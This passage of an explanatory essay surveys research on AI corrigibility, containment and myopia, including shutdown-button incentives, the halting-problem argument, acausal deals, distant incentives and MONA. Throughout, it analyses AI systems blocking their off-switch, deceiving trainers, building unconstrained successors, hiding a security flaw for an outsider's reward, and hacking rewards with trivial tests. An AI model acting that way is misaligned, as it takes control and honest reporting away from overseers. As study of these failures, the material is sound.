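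| Keeping the off-switch usable | −1 to 0 | 30 |
| Telling the truth | −1 or 1 | 22 |
| Avoiding irreversible effects | −1 or 0 | 21 |
| Doing the task | −10 to 10 | 1 |

Acting without approval lowers the first part of the agent's total score by 90 points. The agent could gain at most 85 points by doing so: 44 for truthfulness, 21 for avoiding irreversible effects and 20 for the task. The best policy is therefore always to wait for approval. This remains true for a more competent agent, because the task score is capped.

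The weighted total is still a single number, though, and an agent that could rewrite it would have the same reason to do so as before. Nayebi proves his theorem for a one-round game in which the agent can only act, wait or switch itself off, so it cannot rewrite the total.

Nayebi extends the result to many rounds, and to agents that create other agents, provided that each new agent inherits the same five scores. An agent might accept a loss now for the sake of later rounds, so each safety margin has to exceed anything the agent could gain later. Raising the weights also raises the value of later rounds, and Nayebi finds that higher weights are enough only when the discount factor γ is below one third at best. Above that, designers have to cap the size of the rewards. With γ at 0.3, a reward three steps away counts for less than 3% of an immediate one, so without a cap the theorem covers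 only nearly myopic agents.

The theorem also allows for errors in the learned scores and in the agent's planning. If there are none, the chance of a violation is zero. Otherwise, the upper limit on that chance includes a factor that grows with the number of rounds. When γ is 0.3, this factor is about 73,000 for 10 rounds and 12 billion for 20, so the errors would have to be tiny for the limit to be informative over a long task.

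### The halting problem

Some pessimists argue from the limits of computation rather than the motives of agents. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will finish or run forever. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) uses this result to argue that strict containment is impossible.

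They call a superintelligent machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm to humans, and lets it act otherwise. The strategy needs a checker that takes any program and input, always finishes, and correctly answers whether running the program will harm humans. Their proof that no such checker exists goes as follows:

1. Suppose the checker exists.
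2. Take any program T and any input for it. Write a new program, HaltHarm, which first runs T in isolation and then, if T finishes, does something that harms people.
3. HaltHarm harms people if T finishes, and harms nobody if T runs forever.
4. Give HaltHarm to the checker. Its answer reveals whether T finishes.
5. T could be any program, so the checker would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that nothing can.

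For instance, T could search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if it found one. To determine whether HaltHarm was dangerous, the checker would have to settle a conjecture that Christian Goldbach raised in 1742.

Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to superintelligence. They assume that such a machine could run any program, would receive input as complex as the state of the world, and could take at least one harmful action.

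The proof is correct, but it rules out only a checker that works on every program. People need to judge only the programs they might run, and they can choose which programs to write. A weaker checker could answer "safe", "unsafe" or "unsure", and operators could refuse to run anything not labeled "safe". They would sometimes block a harmless program, which fails the strict definition of containment, but cautious operators would gladly accept that.

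Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that engineers already prove the correctness of restricted kinds of software, such as train-scheduling systems. They reject this approach for superintelligence because they think a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change would need powerful sensors, the world as its input and a programming language that can express any computation. Their theorem doesn't support this claim, which is a guess about what useful machines must be like. Some programs in such a language can't be proved correct, but others can. For example, an agent with a working timer that stops it after a million steps will stop, and knowing this doesn't require solving the halting problem.

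Their example, the busy beaver, supports the other side as much as theirs. A busy beaver is the program of a given size that writes the most symbols before it stops, and no general method can identify one. When they wrote, researchers still could not analyze about 40 programs with only five internal states. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof. Individual cases of a problem can therefore be solved even when the problem has no general solution. But this case took decades, even though its programs are among the smallest anyone studies.

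### What a finite check can settle

Nayebi uses the same reduction to show that no algorithm can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent has any chance of ever violating corrigibility. He is considering agents that attackers have altered, so nobody can rely on their original design. He proves that oversight methods such as amplification and debate can't certify an arbitrary agent as safe for all time either.

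That leaves people to choose between building only agents that can be checked, accepting statistical guarantees, and relying on layers of detection and response. Nayebi doubts that people would restrict what they build, so he pursues the last two options.

A time limit makes the problem solvable in principle. Suppose an inspector asks only whether the agent could violate corrigibility within its first H steps, where H is the length of the inspection, not how far ahead the agent plans. If each step can randomly go one of two ways, 50 steps allow about a quadrillion different runs. That number is finite, so checking every run would give an exact answer, but nobody could check them all.

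Nayebi's theorem states that a fast randomized algorithm can decide whether the chance of a violation within H steps is zero. His proof supports a much weaker but still useful result, that the algorithm can separate agents that never misbehave from agents that misbehave often. The algorithm simulates many runs, adds random noise to protect private data, and declares the agent safe if the measured rate of violations is below a quarter. An agent that misbehaved in one run out of ten would usually pass.

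Without the privacy noise, about three million runs with no violations would give 95% confidence that the violation rate was below one in a million. That bound would apply to the real environment only if the simulation matched it and the agent behaved the same way in both. The runs would also fail to detect an agent that waited until step H + 1 to commit a violation.

### Explanations nobody could follow

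In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2019) claims two further impossibility results: that advanced AIs will be unable to explain some of their decisions accurately, and that people will be unable to understand some of the explanations AIs can give. His standard in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) is an explanation that is both completely accurate and comprehensible.

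By that standard he is very probably right about some decisions. Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan on the basis of a million numbers. The applicant could not follow an accurate explanation that listed them all. "Your debts are too large for your income" is easy to follow but leaves out most of the calculation. If the decision really depended on all million numbers, no short explanation could be complete.

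The argument that unexplainable decisions lead to loss of control assumes that people need a complete explanation of every decision. Often they need to understand only one property of the system, such as why Holtman's agent ignores its input terminal. They can also check some answers without knowing how the system found them, such as the factors of 8,633, which they can multiply together. If only some decisions can't be explained, operators could decline to act on those.

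A pessimist can answer that the decisions people decline may be the ones they most wanted help with. Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that designs molecular machinery and sends out megabytes of instructions for placing trillions of atoms. No person could check what all the instructions were for, so the operators would have to trust the system or give up the technology. Yampolskiy's limits are therefore a bigger problem for methods that rely on people judging each piece of work than for control built into the agent.

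Yampolskiy also holds that advanced AI will be unpredictable. But people who know a system's goal, as they did with Deep Blue, don't need to predict its particular actions. Although they may well not know a trained system's goal, that doesn't follow from the system being smarter than they are.

### Whether safety measures make the fall worse

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, start from the assumption that control will fail and ask whether safety measures do any good. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk, which will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall. Giving it to her would be wrong, because she would fall from a greater height. Their argument about AI has the same form:

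1. A safety failure will happen. By a failure they mean an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect things to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

If the argument is sound, people should not make AI safer. The three philosophers present it as a puzzle because it seems sound but its conclusion is hard to believe. They still find it "remarkably robust".

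They consider the optimist's reply that failure is not certain because safety could improve faster than danger grows, but they doubt it for three reasons. First, every safety measure depends on fallible people and equipment, which limits how reliable it can be. Second, near-perfect safety requires ever finer control, like hitting a shrinking target with a dart, while random damage requires none. Third, even if AI strengthens safety as fast as it strengthens the capacity for harm, the balance will still fluctuate. They compare this to Superman and Lex Luthor both growing stronger, where Luthor needs to get ahead only once and causes a worse disaster the later he does.

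Another reply is that the size of the first failure is the wrong measure. In the example given, a terrorist plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and only the village can be saved. Saving it makes the first attack larger, but is obviously right. Even on this view, the case for safety becomes complicated if a catastrophe is coming whatever people do, and safe-looking AI might attract more money and so bring the catastrophe forward.

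People might also learn from a failure. Cappelen and colleagues answer that if chalk is bad for one climb, it is bad for every climb. But this takes the analogy too far, because a climber who falls starts again from the ground, while developers would still know how to build the same systems after an AI disaster. If they carried on as before, a larger failure would follow, and the deaths from the small early one would come on top of its toll. An early failure is better only if people learn from it and stop or change course.

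They are least sure of their argument about measures that soften a fall. Handles fixed to the rock help the climber go higher, but she can also grab them as she falls, and they concede that the handles "could be a great idea". An off-switch is like a handle because it lets people stop a failure that has already begun. But it would be like chalk if it reassured developers enough to deploy a system they would otherwise have held back, and the switch then failed.

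### No guarantee and likely failure

If corrigibility means 100% safety, not 99.999%, Holtman thinks it is trivial to prove that nobody can ever show an AI to be corrigible, because the people who build it, train it and check the proof are all fallible. He notes that Yampolskiy has written about this. The same standard would rule out nearly everything people use. Alfonseca and colleagues observe that nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't start a chain of events that ends in nuclear war, yet people open apps every day with good reason to feel safe. They say it isn't obvious that the same practical confidence would be justified with a superintelligence. They are right, but this doesn't show how likely a disaster is.

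A control system without a guarantee of safety may be very likely or very unlikely to fail. If the chance of losing control is 1% every year, the chance of losing it at some point in a century is 63%. If the chance starts at 1% and halves each year, the total stays below 2%, even though the system is never perfectly safe. The claim that failure is certain therefore needs evidence that the yearly risk does not shrink quickly enough, and the lack of a safety proof does not provide it.

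Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, try to supply the missing step. They divide the gap between a trained model and the best possible one into three errors:

total error = optimization error + estimation error + approximation error

Optimization error arises because training stops short of the best available solution, estimation error because the data are limited, and approximation error because the model is finite. In practice, all three are above zero. The training objective is also only a rough approximation of what the developers want. Under Goodhart's law, optimizing hard for an imperfect measure can eventually lead to worse results on the real goal. Maier and colleagues think this plausibly happens by default under strong optimization, and that nobody can tell in advance at what point results will start to worsen. If instrumental convergence also holds, the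 system will resist correction once it has passed that point. They conclude that developers need a principled limit on how far they optimize general-purpose AI.

An error above zero may still be tiny, so the argument depends on strong optimization turning small errors into large ones. Maier and colleagues say that, without a mathematical description of the errors, nobody can distinguish harmless errors from those that end in collapse. This uncertainty is a good reason for caution when the possible loss is irreversible, but it does not show that collapse is more likely than not.

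Yudkowsky thinks control is possible but that people are very unlikely to achieve it in time. He has spoken of a textbook from the future that would make it easy to build a robust superintelligence. One of his reasons for pessimism is that natural selection favoured only the spread of genes, yet it produced humans who mostly want other things. Training could likewise produce an AI that doesn't want what its training rewarded. Shah agreed that this was a fundamental problem, but he thought training could go wrong in this way, not that it almost certainly would.

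## How a short horizon and built-in control compare as competence grows

If training produces an AI that doesn't want what its developers rewarded, its competence works against them. A short planning horizon and built-in control are both supposed to help in that case because neither requires the agent to have a good goal. But growing competence weakens them in different ways, and the difference is easy to calculate for the paperclip machine. None of the designers ran this comparison, so the numbers only illustrate how their designs work.

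### The paperclip machine under each design

The machine still makes 10 paperclips a step and can still block its off button during the first step. Let p be the chance that its operators stop it for good after that step, N its planning horizon, and c the share of one step's output that it loses by blocking. If a step lasts a minute, c is 1 when blocking takes the whole minute and 0.1 when it takes six seconds.

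In units of one step's output, complying is worth 1 + (1 − p)(N − 1) and blocking is worth (1 − c) + (N − 1). The machine therefore blocks the button when

p(N − 1) > c

The left side is what the machine expects to lose to shutdown within its horizon, and the right side is what it gives up to prevent that loss. With p at 0.5 and a two-step horizon, the left side is 0.5, so the machine complies when blocking takes a whole step. When blocking takes a tenth of a step, complying is worth 15 paperclips and blocking is worth 19, so the machine blocks, even though its goal and horizon are the same and it has only become quicker at blocking.

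Becoming more reliable at blocking has a similar effect. If an attempt succeeds with probability q, the left side becomes q × p(N − 1). Suppose p is 0.5, the machine has a ten-step horizon, and blocking uses up a whole step. If one attempt in ten succeeds, the left side is 0.45 and the machine complies. If nine in ten succeed, the left side is 4.05 and the machine blocks.

Assuming again that blocking always works, these are the longest horizons at which the machine gains nothing by it:

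| Chance of shutdown after the first step | Blocking costs a whole step | Blocking costs a tenth of a step | Blocking costs a hundredth of a step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 steps | 1 step | 1 step |
| 5% | 21 steps | 3 steps | 1 step |
| 1% | 101 steps | 11 steps | 2 steps |

Only a one-step horizon is safe at every cost above zero, because it leaves the machine with nothing to protect.

The chance of shutdown also rises when the operators find something wrong. Suppose a machine with a ten-step horizon can block the shutdown button by giving up a tenth of a step's output. At a 1% chance of shutdown, its expected loss from leaving the button alone is 0.09 of a step's output, which is less than the 0.1 it would give up by blocking, so it complies. At a 50% chance, the expected loss is much larger than 0.1, so it blocks. The machine could therefore comply through months of ordinary work and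 then block the button the first time anyone had a good reason to press it.

In Holtman's design, the button does nothing in the planning world, so the chance of shutdown doesn't affect the calculation. Complying is worth 10N paperclips and blocking is worth 10N − 10c, so the machine complies whatever its horizon and however likely shutdown is. Armstrong's correcting term also makes complying worth 10c more than blocking.

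That margin shrinks as blocking gets faster, from 10 paperclips when blocking takes a whole step to 1 when it takes a tenth of a step. Suppose the button's casing contains enough scrap metal for 3 paperclips. The slower machine leaves the casing alone, while the faster one melts it down, which disables the button. Holtman's remedy of putting scrap metal closer to the factory works by removing this side benefit.

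The horizon matters again when removing the button has a lasting side benefit. Suppose removal made room for a part that added 0.2 paperclips to every later step. The gain would be 0.2 paperclips over a two-step horizon, 1.8 over ten steps and 19.8 over a hundred. If removal takes a tenth of a step, the gain must exceed 1 paperclip to make it worthwhile, so the ten-step planner removes the button and the two-step planner leaves it. Threatening people into making paperclips, Holtman's example, could also have a lasting benefit, because frightened people may go on helping for a long time. Designers can use both protections at once by leaving the button out of the planning world and ending that world after a few steps.

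A small planning error can also erase a thin margin. Holtman notes that finding the best plan is usually intractable, so a real agent would follow a reasonably good one. For a ten-step planner, a plan 1% worse than the best loses 1 paperclip, which is the whole margin when blocking takes a tenth of a step. Such an agent has no incentive to block the button, but very little reason to reject a plan that happens to block it.

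With Dalrymple's shutdown timer, the machine behaves like a planner whose horizon is the time left. If the deadline comes after ten steps, the machine starts with a horizon of ten and blocks the button at once. By the ninth step its horizon would be two, and it would comply if blocking still took a whole step, but this hardly helps the operators if the machine has already disabled the button. Blocking the button doesn't cancel the penalty for missing the deadline, however, so the operators lose control for at most ten steps.

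For Thornley's agent, assume that a 1% chance of shutdown after the first step remains even if the machine blocks the button. Either choice can then lead to a life of one step or ten:

| Choice | Paperclips if it runs for 1 step | Paperclips if it runs for 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | 10 | 100 |
| Block, at the cost of a whole step | 0 | 90 |
| Block, at the cost of a tenth of a step | 9 | 99 |

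Blocking gives fewer paperclips at both lengths, so a neutral agent complies.

Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that he will either go to jail for not paying his taxes or he won't, and that in both cases he would rather have kept the money. This ignores that paying makes jail less likely. It is a bad way to think about taxes, but it is exactly how Thornley wants an agent to think about shutdown. The small chance of shutdown that remains after blocking matters, because without it a one-step life would be impossible, the two choices would no longer share the same possible lengths of life, and Neutrality would not settle the matter.

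With a 50% chance of shutdown for a machine that complies, the designs compare as follows. The numbers are paperclips as each agent counts them at the first step:

| Design | Comply | Block for a whole step's output | Block for a tenth of a step's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary planner, ten steps | 55 | 90 | 99 |
| Short horizon, two steps | 15 | 10 | 19 |
| Present step only | 10 | 0 | 9 |
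| Timer set to ten steps | 55 | 90 | 99 |
| No button in the planning world, ten steps | 100 | 90 | 99 |
| Thornley's agent, sum over both lengths | 110 | 90 | 108 |

Once blocking shutdown is easy, the two-step planner stops complying. The present-step planner and the two agents with built-in control still comply, but by a margin of only one paperclip, or one at each length for Thornley's agent. Built-in control therefore holds up better than a short horizon as competence grows, provided that developers can build it into the agent. Both approaches work better if blocking stays hard, which is another reason for the several independent off-switches that Thornley proposes.

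### Deals between time steps

The two-step planner behaved as expected from its horizon. But Xu and Hubinger (2021) argue in *Open Problems with Myopia* that a clever agent may act for the sake of the future even if it cares only about the present.

One thought experiment involves a button that has nothing to do with shutdown. Pressing it gives the agent 1 point in the present episode and takes away 10 points in the next. An agent that cares only about the present episode should press it, and this is the desired behavior. An agent that refuses is giving up reward now for more reward later, as a deceptive agent does.

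Now suppose the agent in each episode could make a deal with the one before: "I will leave the button alone if and only if you do." If both press, the current agent gets 1 point from its own press and loses 10 from its predecessor's, for a total of −9. If neither presses, it gets 0. The deal gains the current agent 9 points within its own episode, so even a completely short-sighted agent would accept it.

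The agents in successive episodes can't communicate, but Xu and Hubinger think they may not need to, because they reason in nearly the same way and know it. An agent may conclude that if it decides to leave the button alone, its predecessor probably did too, which is a kind of reasoning called superrationality. The resemblance doesn't have to be close. If the agent thinks its predecessor made the same choice with probability r, pressing is worth 1 − 10r and refraining is worth −10(1 − r), so refraining is better whenever r is above 55%.

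The deal's weak point is that the predecessor has already acted, so pressing now adds a point whatever the predecessor did. An agent that counts only what its action causes will therefore press, while one that treats its choice as evidence about similar agents may refrain. The first agent has no predecessor, so refraining only loses it a point, unless it is unsure that it is the first.

Xu and Hubinger also describe a case in which an agent might serve its past self. The agent can press STOP, which ends everything and earns it 1 point, or DEFERENCE, which loses it 1 point and gives 10 to the agent in the previous episode. An agent that already exists seems to have no reason to defer, but it might suspect that it is only a simulation, which its past self is running to decide whether to let it exist. In that case, it would come to exist only if it deferred. A deployed system that reasoned this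 way might keep serving the aims of earlier versions of itself long after they had stopped running.

### Uncertainty about its own time step

An agent can also be unsure when it is. In another version of the button, a press still earns 1 point now, but it takes 10 points from every agent after step 1,000. An agent that knows it is at step 5 will press. One that doesn't know its step has to allow for the possibility that it is among those who lose 10 points. If it gives that possibility probability x, pressing is worth

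1 − 10x

so it refrains when x is above 10%. For instance, if it thinks it is equally likely to be at any of 1,100 steps, x is about 9% and it presses. With 1,200 possible steps, x is about 17% and it refrains. No deal is involved, and the agent cares only about its own step.

Xu and Hubinger show the same effect with two selfish players, Alice and Bob. Each gets 1 point if both cooperate. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 points and the other loses 1, so each is normally tempted to defect. The temptation goes away if there is a 50% chance that the game swaps their moves, counting Alice's choice as Bob's and Bob's as Alice's. Because neither knows whose position they will end up in, a lone defector now expects (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5 points. That is less than the 1 point from cooperating, so both players have a selfish reason to cooperate.

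Real systems have a version of this uncertainty, because they may be unable to tell training from deployment. If a short-sighted agent gives up little by behaving well and could gain a large reward by reaching deployment, a small chance of being in training could be enough to make it deceptive.

### Agents that refuse to make deals

These problems come from agents that reason too well, so Xu and Hubinger suggest building one that reasons differently. An agent following what they call "dumb decision theory" would always defect against copies of itself, break any deal with its past or future selves, never doubt which agent it is, and never give anything up for the chance to exist. It would never turn itself into a different kind of agent or build one.

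Causal decision theory, which considers only what an action causes, meets most of these conditions. But it does worse than its rivals on problems like the button, so Xu and Hubinger expect an agent that follows it to rewrite itself. A short-sighted agent should have less incentive to do so, because most of the benefit would come after its horizon. But a commenter on *Open Problems with Myopia* thinks short-sightedness would be hard to guarantee, since long-term values seem likely to become dominant once a system reasons for long enough.

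Another commenter doubted that it would help for an agent to be certain about its own identity, because it can be quite certain that it is in a simulation. It would need the more specific belief that it is on an ordinary planet and that ordinary people built it, and the commenter didn't think developers could shape an AI's beliefs that precisely. The same objection applies to BoMAI, the boxed agent of Cohen and colleagues. Xu and Hubinger suggest that BoMAI might avoid uncertainty about its situation by planning with only its most probable model of the world. That works if the agent thinks a simulation is unlikely, but if its most probable model is a simulation, it will plan only for that.

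Training may offer a better answer. The commenter who worried about long-term values also argued that current reinforcement learning pushes reward-seekers to break such deals. The usual methods make an action more likely when it earns more reward than the alternatives. Pressing the button earns 1 point more than refraining, whatever the previous agent did, so training makes pressing more likely. This argument holds only if training includes situations like the button. Training must also select single actions, because selection between whole agents may favour the ones that cooperate.

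### Selection across episodes

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, had already shown this in very simple systems. They had an agent play a game against its own previous move, with these rewards:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting earns half a point more at the present step but lowers the next step's reward by one point. An agent averages 0 per step if it always cooperates and −0.5 if it always defects. The researchers set the discount factor to zero, so training counted only the present reward. A properly myopic agent should then defect, and under ordinary training the agents almost always did.

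The results changed when the researchers added population-based training. This method trains many agents side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate. An agent that happened to cooperate was earning better rewards by the time the method compared agents, so the method copied it. None of the agents had to look ahead, because selection favoured the same behaviour that foresight would have produced.

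Cooperation appeared even when the method compared agents after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that an agent that cooperates now was probably also cooperating on the previous step, so it tends to be receiving the benefit when agents are compared. They found a similar effect without a population, using Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. Because it mostly repeated its last move, its estimates gave too much weight to cooperation after cooperation, which earns 0, and defection after defection, which earns −0.5. Cooperating therefore looked about as good as defecting.

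Their remedy was to rotate the agents through separate copies of the game so that each agent's sacrifice benefited the next agent. This brought cooperation close to the level of ordinary training, although it still reached as much as 20% with ten agents and a comparison at every step. The remedy failed in a more realistic simulation, where a system recommended news articles and earned its score by predicting what users would click. Population-based training made the predictions more accurate, but it also changed the users' interests faster and further. The extra change appeared only in systems that were more than 60% accurate, so in this simulation at least, only the more capable systems found the long-term strategy.

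The experiments show that agents with a discount factor of zero can still behave non-myopically. They are no guide to how often today's models do so, because they are six years old and each agent in the game had only one adjustable number. Developers also select between whole models when they train several versions and keep the one that performs best. If they judge performance by how many users remain months later, they could favour a model that gives something up now to keep users.

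### Successors and trade

An agent with a short horizon can also affect the distant future by trading with others who care about what happens then. After Dalrymple described his laundry-folding robot, John Wentworth pointed out that it might build a second AI with no time limit. The second AI would gather resources for years, and the robot could promise a share of them to anyone who helped with the laundry in the next ten minutes. Dalrymple accepted the objection, saying that his timer avoids creating new reasons to seek long-term power but doesn't remove reasons that other agents supply.

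Agents could together pursue a long-term project even if each had a short horizon. Suppose each robot runs for ten minutes and a new one starts every five. A robot could pay its older neighbour for work that will produce benefits only after the neighbour has stopped, and cover the cost by selling similar work to its younger neighbour. Through a long enough chain of such deals, the robots would pursue a project lasting years.

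In the paperclip example, trade works like a side benefit. When disabling the button takes a tenth of a step, an outsider who hands over two paperclips immediately can get the present-step planner, Holtman's ten-step planner and Thornley's agent to do it. None of these designs was meant to resist bribery. The defence is to control what the agent can receive and from whom, which gets harder as it deals with more people and AI systems.

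A successor doesn't have to share its maker's limits either. Dalrymple's penalty applies only if the robot itself is still running at the deadline, so the robot has no reason to put a timer on anything it builds. If the robot can't be completely sure that its shutdown will work, the penalty may even give it a reason to build a guard and leave it behind to make sure the robot shuts down. In the laundry example, the penalty is 10,000 points, so a 0.1% chance of failure lowers the robot's expected score by 10 points, as much as it can earn in a minute of perfect folding. Building a guard would therefore be worthwhile if it took less than a minute.

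Dalrymple replied that designers shouldn't set the penalty too high. As long as the constant C stays below 1 divided by the chance of failure, the most the robot can gain from a guard is less than the value of the whole task, and he guessed that building a successor would take more effort than that gain would justify. He is surely right about a robot in a laundry room. But a more capable agent could build a successor with less effort, and an agent that has finished its task early has no better use for the remaining time.

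Successors are a problem for built-in control as well. Holtman's agent plans in a world where its interlocks don't exist. It would build a second agent only to earn more reward in that world, so it is unlikely to give the second agent interlocks. His cap on expected reward applies to the combined power of both agents. If the total exceeds the cap while the second agent is still under construction, the interlock stops the project. If it exceeds the cap later, the interlock stops the first agent but leaves the second one running.

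### Rewards from far away

A reward-seeker is an AI system that aims to score well on the measure used to train it. It seems fairly easy to control, because its developers decide what scores well. In 2026, alignment researchers asked whether such a system might also respond to distant incentives, which are rewards from people or AIs other than its developers, possibly given long after the behavior they reward.

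Even a system with a short horizon can have a reason to care what somebody in the future wants. That person could run the system many times in situations that look just like its present one and reward it for acting in their interest. If the system can't tell the original from the reruns, it has an immediate reason to care what that person wants. The person would be deliberately exploiting the system's uncertainty about its own time step.

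For example, a system that finds a security flaw might earn 1 point from its developers for reporting it, or 10 points from an outsider for keeping quiet. If y is the probability that the outsider controls its reward, keeping quiet is worth 10y and reporting is worth 1 − y. The system keeps quiet when y is above 1/11, or about 9%. If the outsider offers 1,000 points, about 0.1% is enough. Developers could limit the damage by training the system to care about a score with a fixed maximum and giving that maximum for honest work. The outsider couldn't offer more than the developers do, and the threshold would rise to 50%, so the outsider would have to convince the system that it was more likely to be in a rerun than in the original.

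This may never happen, because the outsider has to be able to carry out the offer and the system has to believe it. Training also discourages the system from responding to distant incentives in ways that reduce its reward during training. But the commenter who expects reward-seekers to break deals still worries about this and thinks the training pressure against it may be weak or absent. During training, the outsider would probably want the same behavior that the developers reward. A system that intended to serve the outsider later would then behave well, and training would have nothing to correct.

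### Myopic training and myopic thinking

Xu and Hubinger distinguish myopic training, which rewards a system only for the present episode, from myopic cognition, in which the system cares only about the present episode. They say that myopic training might produce myopic cognition but doesn't guarantee it, and that nobody has yet precisely defined myopic cognition.

Myopic training could fail to produce a short horizon in at least two ways. A goal with no end date may be simpler than the same goal with one, and training may favour the simpler version. Hubinger has also argued that training could lengthen the horizon of a system with the wrong goal. A system that cared only about the present would pursue that goal openly and score badly. One that cared about the future would have a reason to do what its trainers wanted for now, to keep them from changing its goal. It would score better, so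 training would reinforce its long horizon.

A system may also never come to care about what happens after the episode, and many machine learning researchers expect this. Training gives it no reward for anything after that point, so it isn't obvious why it would care. The dispute is about which kinds of system training produces most easily, and the simple experiments of Krueger and colleagues can't settle it.

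This question matters less for Holtman's short-horizon agent, whose code contains an explicit N. The agent could still make deals with other time steps, but only if its planning world represented them. A trained language model has no such number to inspect. A reply beneath *Open Problems with Myopia* concludes that rewarding myopic behaviour will probably not be enough, and that developers will have to shape the system's internals directly.

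Developers can at least run a test. Normally, nothing a system does in one episode affects its reward in the next, so long-sighted and short-sighted systems may behave identically. The button links the episodes, which gives the two kinds of system a reason to behave differently. But the result could be hard to interpret, because, as Xu and Hubinger point out, any sequence of actions is consistent with some short-sighted goal, such as never pressing the button. A system that refuses to press might be planning ahead, keeping a deal with its selves in other episodes, or just avoiding buttons. A system that presses might still be long-sighted if it has recognised the test.

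## What a short horizon costs in usefulness

A short horizon would be a poor safeguard if nobody wanted to use systems that had one. People want AI to run projects, do research and build large software, all of which take planning. Whether a system with a short horizon can do this work depends on how much of the planning people can do for it.

### Engineers without a chief executive

In 2022, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued that people could do enough of the long-term planning themselves. They imagined a competition between two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. They counted an engineer's goals as short-term because others can judge a finished bridge design or program on its merits, and a chief executive's as long-term because nobody can judge a strategy with confidence until the firm has carried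 it out. They doubted that an AI with long-term goals could take control from people who already had powerful short-term AI on their side.

Their main reason was that cleverness helps less the further ahead one looks. A sophisticated weather model is much more accurate than the seasonal average for tomorrow, but hardly more accurate for a particular day next year. They expected the same of business and politics, where so many people react to one another that elaborate plans soon go wrong. They also thought long-term planners would be hard to train, because an agent rewarded only at the end of a long task would have very little success to learn from. If each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, the agent will reach the end of a 100-step task 37% of the time, but a 1,000-step task only about once in 23,000 attempts.

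Their evidence about people was weaker. They cited Swedish army entrance tests in which future chief executives and politicians scored lower than people who went into engineering, law or medicine. Commenters pointed out that firms also choose executives for charisma and experience, which lowers the group's average score even if intelligence helps at every level. One added that the high pay of chief executives suggests their abilities make a large difference to a firm.

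Another commenter objected to the comparison with weather, because money and technology accumulate. A planner can't predict the next decade in detail, but it can expect that more resources will help. Barak and Edelman also noted in a footnote that, in the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a human and a chess engine regularly beat engines playing alone. No major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since the program AlphaZero appeared, presumably because the human no longer adds anything. A chess game is short-term by their definition, so this doesn't refute their argument, but it shows that a human partner's contribution can disappear.

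### A horizon that creeps upward

Even if short-term systems can do most of the work, firms may not stick to them. One commenter suggested that long-term systems might be only slightly better, by about the improvement that 50% more computing power would bring, but that even this could lead almost everyone to adopt them.

The same commenter worried that horizons might lengthen gradually if companies always built systems with the longest horizon that worked well at the time. A horizon that starts at one hour and doubles every year reaches about six weeks after ten years, although no single year's increase looks reckless. Another participant replied that they expected training costs to rise and benefits to shrink as horizons lengthened, so the most economical horizon might stay far too short for planning a takeover. That was a reasonable guess, but relying on it would make safety depend on which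 horizon is most economical.

The commenter instead proposed choosing a task that takes a long time and trying to do it using only systems optimized over shorter periods. This is difficult because results are so informative. A firm can judge an AI engineer's code by reading it and asking for an explanation, or it can run the code and see what users say. Running the code usually reveals more, especially if the AI writes better code than anyone at the firm, but it also rewards the AI for tampering with the logs or misleading users.

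### Approval in place of foresight

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) is an attempt to get long tasks done without rewarding an agent for distant results. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The agent optimizes only for the short term, while an overseer considers the longer-term consequences of its actions.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, training makes an action more likely if it leads to a high total over the whole task. Under MONA, training considers only the present step:

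rᴵ + rᴬ

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward for what the action achieves, and rᴬ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action will help later. For example, when an agent writes a sensible outline for a report, it has achieved nothing yet, so rᴵ may be zero, but the overseer expects the outline to be useful and gives it a high rᴬ. Training then makes good outlines more likely, even though writing the outline gets no reward from the finished report.

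The aim is to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through a combination of steps that would not have earned it separately. For example, an agent might disable a sensor and then exploit its absence. The overseer doesn't have to recognise the plan, because disabling the sensor earns little approval if it looks pointless, and the later reward doesn't affect whether training reinforces that step.

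Farquhar and colleagues use a diagram of causes and effects like Holtman's to prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control any later state or reward. The agent still has an incentive to influence the approval it is about to receive, and MONA doesn't prevent it from describing a bad action persuasively or flattering its overseer. They therefore recommend combining MONA with scalable oversight.

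### Three places to cheat

"MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking" compares MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In the two settings with language models, both methods used the same rewards, so any difference in results came from how far into the future each method optimized reward.

In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote ten tests for each programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model graded the tests for validity and correctness, but was not instructed to check whether they covered the whole problem. The reward for the code depended on how many of the tests it passed, so the model could cheat by writing tests that were correct but trivial. MONA co-author David Lindner described a typical case in a 2025 interview with Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast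 AXRP. For a problem about counting items in a list, the model would test only an empty list, for which the answer is zero, and then write code that always returned zero.

The grade for the tests carried a tenth of the weight of the reward for the code. With some invented grades, the two methods compare as follows:

| Tests | Reward for the tests | Reward for the code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 0.07 | 1.00 | 1.07 |
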